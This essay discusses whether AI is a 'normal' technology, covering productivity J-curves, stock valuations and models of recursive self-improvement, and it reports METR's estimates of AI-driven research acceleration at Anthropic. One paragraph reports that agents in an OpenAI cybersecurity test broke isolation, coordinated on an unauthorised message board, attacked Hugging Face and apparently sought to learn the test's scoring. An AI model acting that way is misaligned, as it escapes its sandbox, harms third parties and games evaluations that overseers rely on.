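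Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how redesigning a business affects productivity statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For three years, ten of them redesign the business instead. Annual output falls to 90, so the firm looks 10% less productive, although the ten are creating something valuable that its accounts do not record. If they then return to their old work and the new design raises each worker's output by 20%, annual output rises to 120. A graph of measured productivity over time therefore dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

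For a whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly

error ≈ s_K · g_K − s_I · g_I

Here s_K is the share of output that comes from existing unrecorded assets, such as new designs and trained staff, and g_K is how fast these assets are growing. s_I is new spending on such assets as a share of output, and g_I is how fast that spending is growing. If s_K is 10%, g_K is 10% and s_I is 5%, official figures understate productivity growth by one percentage point when new spending grows by 40% a year. If its growth slows to 5%, they overstate productivity growth by 0.75 points.

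The theory can easily become an excuse, because any missing gains could still be to come. McKinsey's flat 37% fits the bottom of a J-curve and a technology with little to offer equally well. But the theory can be tested, because its equation implies that measured productivity growth should pick up once companies stop rapidly increasing their spending on reorganisation. If it stays flat for several years after that, the J-curve explanation is wrong for AI.

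Economists can look for the pattern in individual firms without waiting for it to appear in the whole economy. Companies that adopted AI early and reorganised should at first fall behind similar companies, then overtake them. Kristina McElheran and colleagues reported such a pattern among American manufacturers in 2025. But their data predate ChatGPT and cover uses such as predicting when machines would break down, so the result may not hold for language models.

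Brynjolfsson also bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth outside farming would average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to the end of 2029. Losing would count against the idea that large gains were about to arrive, but he could win without AI being responsible, since productivity can rise for many reasons.

### Would a crash mean that AI does not work?

Like the railway and internet booms, the AI boom involves heavy borrowing, loans and investments from suppliers, and construction ahead of proven profits. AI looks less like the metaverse because its use is growing. It also differs from the telecoms boom in the speed of Anthropic's revenue growth and the reported shortage of computing power. But the chips have a short life, which makes them a riskier investment than rails or fibre. Investors cannot tell from these comparisons whether present share prices are too high.

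Shares can fall a long way without any change in the technology. In a standard textbook formula, a company's value is

P = D/(r − g)

where D is next year's payout to shareholders, r is the yearly return they demand and g is the rate at which they expect the payout to grow. If r is 8% and g is 5%, the company is worth 33 times its payout. If higher interest rates raise r to 9%, it is worth 25 times, a fall of a quarter, although nobody has changed their forecast of its profits. Derek Halpenny, a researcher at the bank MUFG, gave higher interest rates as the main reason for November's losses (The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026)).

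Competition can also hurt shareholders when a technology succeeds. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan. If rival models are nearly as good, most of AI's benefits may go to its users, as most of the benefits of cheap fibre did.

A crash would still be likely to delay new AI abilities, because companies that could not borrow would train fewer large models and some research would stop. Existing models would keep the abilities they already have, and developers who can get a program written for a few dollars would continue to use them even if Nvidia's shares halved. After the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq took until 2015 to regain its peak of March 2000, but by then about three billion people were using the internet.

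## Is AI a different kind of technology, or a normal one?

Railways and the internet are a good guide to AI only if AI is the same kind of technology. Some researchers think it is, and expect its effects to take decades to arrive, as electricity's did. Others think AI is different because it can act without a person directing each step, or because it can do research, including research on better AI.

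### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known argument for slow change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they call it "normal" to reject both utopian and dystopian accounts, which tend to treat AI as a separate species. A technology can be normal in their sense and still be important, as electricity is.

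*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products built with it, and both from adoption. Narayanan uses programming as an example in his slides on the paper. Language models are the invention, and AI code editors are the product. The people now making simple apps with them are early adopters, and software tailored to each user might come last. Each stage moves at its own pace, and better models speed up only the first.

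Benchmarks measure the first stage too, so Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor guide to economic effects. A model can pass a bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, often for good reasons. In 2021 researchers tested a program that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two-thirds of the cases at their hospital, although it had done much better in its maker's own tests.

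Economists make the comparison with electricity more precise. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts its users to invent things of their own. A better transistor did nothing for people with poor hearing until someone designed a hearing aid around it. Chip makers and hearing-aid makers each profit from the other's inventions without paying for them, so both tend to invest too little, which is one reason such technologies spread slowly. Most economists who write about AI put it in this class. The label fits AI well, but we can't tell from it how fast AI will change things, because the class also includes steam engines and computers.

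Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) replies that AI looks normal partly because people have become used to it. Chatbots already answer most people's everyday questions well enough, so users don't notice improvements that are obvious to programmers. People can also use a chatbot at work long before their employer approves one.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI companies, which need no outside approval to use their own models. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher there went from almost no use of coding agents in February 2026 to about $600 worth a day by late August. So even if hospitals take decades to adopt AI, the models could improve very quickly.

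### AI as a cultural and social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think a large model is a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that the debate about intelligent machines starts from a mistake. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but nobody thinks the market is a person. Their co-author Cosma Shalizi writes on his website (CRS 2025) that language models "are not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

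On this view, AI could still change a great deal, as printing did. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) describe it as another stage in a long industrial revolution and expect it to matter in different ways than stories about superintelligence suggest. The useful questions would then be who controls AI's summaries and whose knowledge they leave out.

The comparison explains a lot about chatbots, which depend on human writing for most of what they can do. It explains less about a system that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, or proves a theorem nobody had proved before. Farrell and his colleagues could say that the system was recombining methods people had written down, but human mathematicians do that too. A social technology can also be an agent. A company, for example, organises people's knowledge, and it also signs contracts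 and pursues aims.

### Machines that act on their own

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI is an agent, whereas every earlier invention was a tool. A printing press cannot decide which books to print, and an atom bomb cannot choose its target. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues similarly in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that autonomy is one of the features that will make AI hard to contain.

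The claim is doubtful when stated so broadly, because thermostats also make decisions and trading programs have bought and sold shares unsupervised for decades. The change is that systems can now choose more steps for themselves in situations their makers did not foresee.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

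The attack gives Harari and Suleyman's view some support, since no printing press has done anything comparable. But OpenAI set up the test and supplied the tools, and better isolation might have contained the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor can treat the attack as a serious engineering failure, like a boiler explosion, that calls for better safeguards. The incident shows that agents can do things their developers did not intend, but it does not show whether developers can learn to prevent this.

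### Inventing a method of invention

AI may also be different because it could help people make other inventions. In a 2018 paper, the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern suggested that deep learning could be both a general-purpose technology and "the invention of a method of invention". They took the phrase from Zvi Griliches, who had studied hybrid corn in the 1950s. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding a suitable variety for each region, so it produced many inventions.

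AI is a method of invention and helps to improve AI, but neither trait alone makes it unprecedented. Microscopes were also a method of invention. Engineers have used machine tools to make more accurate machine tools for two centuries, and they design new computers on old ones.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines without us, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People now call this recursive self-improvement, but the term causes confusion because some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, and others only for progress with no human help (METR research note, 2026).

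### When does feedback speed up progress?

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build its next generation of AI. Each generation makes the company's researchers s times as fast, but also needs d times as much work as the one before, so it takes d/s times as long to build.

| Speed-up from each generation (s) | Growth in the work needed (d) | Months for generations 1 to 5 |
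|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (AI gives no help) | 1.5 | 12, 18, 27, 41, 61 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 12, 15, 19, 23, 29 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 |

In the last row, research speeds up by more than ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates. If the pattern never changed, the company would finish infinitely many generations within 60 months. That is impossible, so eventually s would have to fall or d would have to rise.

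Progress slows down in the second row but not in the last. The two are easy to confuse because in both, AI makes each generation arrive sooner than it would have otherwise. The company could hide the slowdown in the second row by adding 25% more staff and computers for each generation, which would bring the time back to a steady 12 months.

Computer chips have followed a similar pattern. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a similar rate because companies kept hiring more researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can accelerate while each improvement takes more work, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results.

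### Bottlenecks

The example also assumes that AI speeds up all of the work. Suppose 20% of it cannot be sped up, perhaps because researchers have to wait for experiments on a limited number of chips. If AI does the other 80% at a times the original speed, the same arithmetic as for coding and software releases gives an overall research speed of

1/(0.2 + 0.8/a)

which can never exceed 5. Suppose a doubles with each generation and, as in the last row above, each generation takes 1.2 times as much work:

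| Generation | AI's speed on the 80% | Overall research speed | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 16 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| 6 | 32 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| 7 | 64 | 4.7 | 7.6 |

Progress nearly doubles in pace and then slows, even though AI keeps getting better at its share of the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a growth spurt. Another reason they give to expect one is that some improvements have a ceiling. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

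Experiments may be the tightest bottleneck. Cunningham and his colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. Nobody knows how well clever researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of chips. One study that tried to measure this was inconclusive.

Training data could also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can discard the wrong answers, but that this is much harder in fields without automatic checks.

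Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches will clear them quickly and then be of little use until someone builds a taller one. This is consistent with METR's NanoGPT test, in which agents made only small gains on a program that people had already optimised heavily.

Money can loosen some of these limits. A better model earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data for the next one. This slower feedback loop already operates at companies like Anthropic, and it could continue even if the research feedback loop stalled.

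### What AI companies report about their research

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work, and OpenAI later reported that its agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

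A larger share of AI-led work does not necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for pace, which is met when AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached this threshold.

That finding is now out of date. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and estimated in November that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. That estimate moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Progress on that index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence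 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring or a single breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

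METR is a more independent source than the companies. It does not accept payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But its data came from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

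The result also depends on three models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more warnings from METR. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

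Anthropic has since changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already met the threshold in July.

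### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A doubling of pace fits both an explosion in its early stages and the growth spurt in the second table. To tell them apart, Cunningham and his colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if a company stopped adding staff and computers. In their model this happens if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, e is the gain in research effort from each extra point on the ECI, and c is how strongly better algorithms raise the ECI. They put r at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs had both been growing roughly threefold a year. They estimate c at about 6.5, so e has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points, and those points have to double the company's research effort, which requires roughly 15% more effort per point.

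Cunningham and his colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. They base this on reports from Anthropic's staff that Claude made them four times as productive after models had improved by 16 points (4^(1/16) is about 1.09), though they think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same arithmetic gives only 2% to 4% per point.

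Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The two estimates differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about how much AI helps. With the lower survey figures, the feedback in Cunningham's model would also have to be about 4 to 7 times stronger.

Both estimates came out before METR's November report. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued, among other things, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's finding weakens that argument, at least for Anthropic, but it does not refute his argument from diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI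 research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already does well, where persistence turns up many easy gains.

The feedback is probably also getting stronger, so an average over two years could miss a recent change. By October, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, this would put Anthropic above Cunningham's threshold if the new model was less than 4.5 points better than Mythos 5. METR does not take the figure literally, because it comes from quick polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

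Cunningham and his colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This suggests that human judgment about what to try next may not remain a bottleneck in research. But McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

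### Observations that would tell the views apart

| What to watch | Expected if AI is a normal technology | Expected if AI is different in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Hospitals, courts and power grids take decades to rely on AI | They hand over important decisions within a few years |
| Jobs | AI takes over tasks, and people direct and check its work | Employers stop hiring people for whole occupations |
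| Research | Progress slows when staff and computing stop growing | Progress keeps accelerating without more of either |
| Range of abilities | Fast gains stay mostly in tasks a computer can check | Fast gains spread to law, management and physical work |

The test about jobs is stricter than it sounds. The economist James Bessen looked at about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Other technologies changed people's work and how many workers employers needed. If AI eliminated several large occupations within ten years, it would be hard to call AI a normal technology.

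Both views could also be partly right. Cunningham and his colleagues think any acceleration in the near term will most likely be narrow, with rapid gains in programming and mathematics and slow progress in messier work. In that case, AI research could speed up greatly while most workplaces change at about the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect. We can test the cultural view by seeing whether models keep improving in areas where people have left few records to learn from.

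The research test is the most direct, but nobody has run it because AI companies keep adding staff and chips. A shortage of computing could create the test by accident. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and if computing became scarce while model improvement kept accelerating, the feedback would have to be strong. Companies could also run a smaller version on purpose. Cunningham and his colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, then comparing how much each team achieves. They suggest using AI agents for some of the labour to reduce the cost.
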